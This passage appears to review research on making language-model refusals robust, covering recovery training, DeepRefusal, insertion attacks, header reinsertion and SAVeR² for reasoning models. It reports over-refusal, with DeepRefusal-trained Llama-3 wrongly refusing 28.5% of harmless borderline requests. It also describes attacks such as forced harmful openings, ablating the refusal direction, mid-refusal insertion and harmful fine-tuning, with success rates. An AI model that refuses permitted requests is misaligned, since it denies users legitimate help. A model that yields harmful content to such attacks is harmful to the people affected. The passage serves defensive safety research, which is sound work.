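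On Llama-2, the team also tested training on recovery examples of the kind Qi and colleagues used. This worked about as well as the more elaborate method, with 0.8% harmful responses after a harmful opening and the same 4.4% after fine-tuning on Dolly. The main results don't include a model trained only to match the exaggerated teacher, so it's hard to know how much the penalty on individual tokens contributes.

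The team also used the method to repair models after fine-tuning, and the results show how much robustness to harmful requests can differ from robustness to harmful openings. A Llama-3.1 model gave harmful responses to 25.5% of requests after fine-tuning on Dolly and to 1.0% after repair, slightly below its original 1.4%. In a separate comparison with harmful openings, repaired models still had an ASR of 44.5%, close to the 47.4% of models without the benign fine-tuning, so the repair roughly restored the original models' limited robustness to these openings. Three methods designed to preserve safety during fine-tuning left the ASR higher, between 69.3% and 73.4%.

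### Refusing when the internal signal is missing

Xie and colleagues combine recovery examples with interference inside the network. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activations largely controls whether it refuses. Researchers estimate this direction from the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests. If $\hat r$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, then replacing an activation $h$ with

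$$h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h$$

removes the component along it, and the model usually complies. Their method, DeepRefusal, makes this replacement at random during training while the model learns to refuse anyway. Each layer has a 50% chance of selection, and each token position within it has another 50% chance, so any given activation loses the refusal direction about a quarter of the time.

For Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal cut the ASR after a harmful opening from 86.8% to 0.4%. It also cut the ASR of an attack that removes the refusal direction from 92.5% to 0.2%. Training variants separate the contributions of its two parts:

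| Training | ASR after a harmful opening | ASR with the refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples only | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| Random removal only | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Each part protects against the attack it resembles and does almost nothing against the other. A model can therefore be unable to stop a harmful answer once the answer has begun, even if its refusal mechanism is hard to disable inside the network.

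Nobody has reported whether DeepRefusal's protection survives later fine-tuning. Spreading refusal over several internal mechanisms might make it harder to remove by accident, but an attacker who fine-tunes on harmful answers can change any of the weights, including those that support the new mechanisms. The method also has drawbacks for ordinary users. After DeepRefusal training, Llama-3 wrongly refused 28.5% of harmless borderline requests, compared with 20.0% when the training used recovery examples without random removal. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.89 to 5.94.

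### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Recovery examples start with harmful text, but a response can also turn harmful later. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off a refusal at a random point, inserting a short piece of a harmful answer, and letting the model continue. This random insertion attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-It.

They then trained models on such cases. For each harmful request, they tried inserting a 50-token harmful piece at 32 random points in a refusal. They picked the point where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text relative to restarting a refusal, and trained it to refuse from there. The table gives the ASR for Llama-2-7B-Chat with harmful pieces of 25 and 100 tokens.

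| Training | Opening, 25 tokens | Opening, 100 tokens | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from insertions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Models trained to recover from harmful openings only partly learned to recover from insertions. Models trained on insertions recovered from openings nearly as well as those trained on openings. This second kind of transfer was weaker in Gemma, where the attack success rate after a 25-token opening was 13.8% for the model trained on insertions and 7.1% for the model trained on openings.

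Insertion training seems relevant to harmful fine-tuning because a harmfully fine-tuned model that is forced to begin with a refusal often abandons it partway through and produces harmful text. In the insertion attack, harmful text also follows a refusal. But the main experiments don't include later fine-tuning, and the gradient argument applies here too. If the model learns to break off harmful text wherever it occurs, training on long harmful answers will work against that behavior at every position.

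### Using safety that the model already has

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues got a model to start refusing in the middle of a harmful response without training it to recover at that point. They did this by reinserting the assistant header, the few special tokens that mark the start of each reply in a chat model.

The model's internal states suggest why. Its states for harmful and harmless responses overlapped at the last token it had written but separated clearly at the inserted header, and the separation grew as the response got longer. The model apparently still represents the text as harmful, but this doesn't affect what it writes while it is continuing a sentence. The header returns it to the position where its safety training taught it to refuse or comply.

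This kind of defense works without recovery training, so later fine-tuning can't erase a trained recovery behavior. But it depends on the model still distinguishing harmful from harmless text. Leong and colleagues found that this distinction survived identity-shifting training in Llama-2 but weakened in the last layers after harmful training. That would make the inserted header more reliable after benign fine-tuning than after harmful fine-tuning. The defense also requires control over how the model generates text, which a company has when it runs the model on its own servers but not when others run downloaded copies.

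### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model's visible reasoning comes before its final answer, so the response can contain harmful details even if the answer begins with a refusal.

*SAVeR²* trains for this with reinforcement learning. Another model scores each response on four criteria, rather than once for safety: whether the reasoning assesses the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer are both free of harmful content, whether they agree with each other, and whether the answer offers useful advice. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on a benchmark that grades the reasoning and final answer separately. STAR-1 trains the model to imitate curated examples of safety reasoning.

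| Training | Safe answers | Safe reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 24.6% |
| STAR-1 | 93.5% | 45.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with one safety score | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| SAVeR² | 98.9% | 77.9% |

Reinforcement learning with a single score made the answers almost perfectly safe but left the reasoning nearly as unsafe as before. This resembles shallow alignment in an ordinary chat model, where training mostly changes the few tokens that determine the score. The more detailed scores also changed the reasoning, but the benefit depended on model size. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, only 30.6% of the reasoning was safe after SAVeR², compared with 95.8% of the answers.

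The main experiments don't test harmful openings or later fine-tuning. They do include jailbreaks that disguise the request, and the 7-billion-parameter model resisted nearly all of them. However, these attacks don't insert text into the model's reasoning.

Part of SAVeR² deals with a related conflict during training. When an update that improves safety would make the model worse at tasks such as math, the method removes the conflicting part. With safety gradient $g_s$ and task gradient $g_r$, the corrected safety gradient is

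$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

For example, if $g_s=(1,-1)$ and $g_r=(0,1)$, the result is $(1,0)$. This protects math ability during safety training, but it doesn't protect safety during later math training. A company could apply the same correction in reverse to its customers' fine-tuning runs, but like constrained fine-tuning, this would work only where the company controls the training.

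The targeted completion study tested harmful openings on Qwen3-8B, a model that can reason. It forced these openings on responses to 384 requests and counted how many responses reasoned explicitly about safety. Before the training, 145 did, but 136 of those were still harmful. After the training, 231 did, and 196 of those (85%) were safe. The paper concludes that the model had begun to use reasoning to prevent harm. However, responses without such reasoning were safe almost as often after the training, in 125 of 153 cases (82%). The training clearly improved recovery, but these counts are little evidence that the reasoning was responsible.
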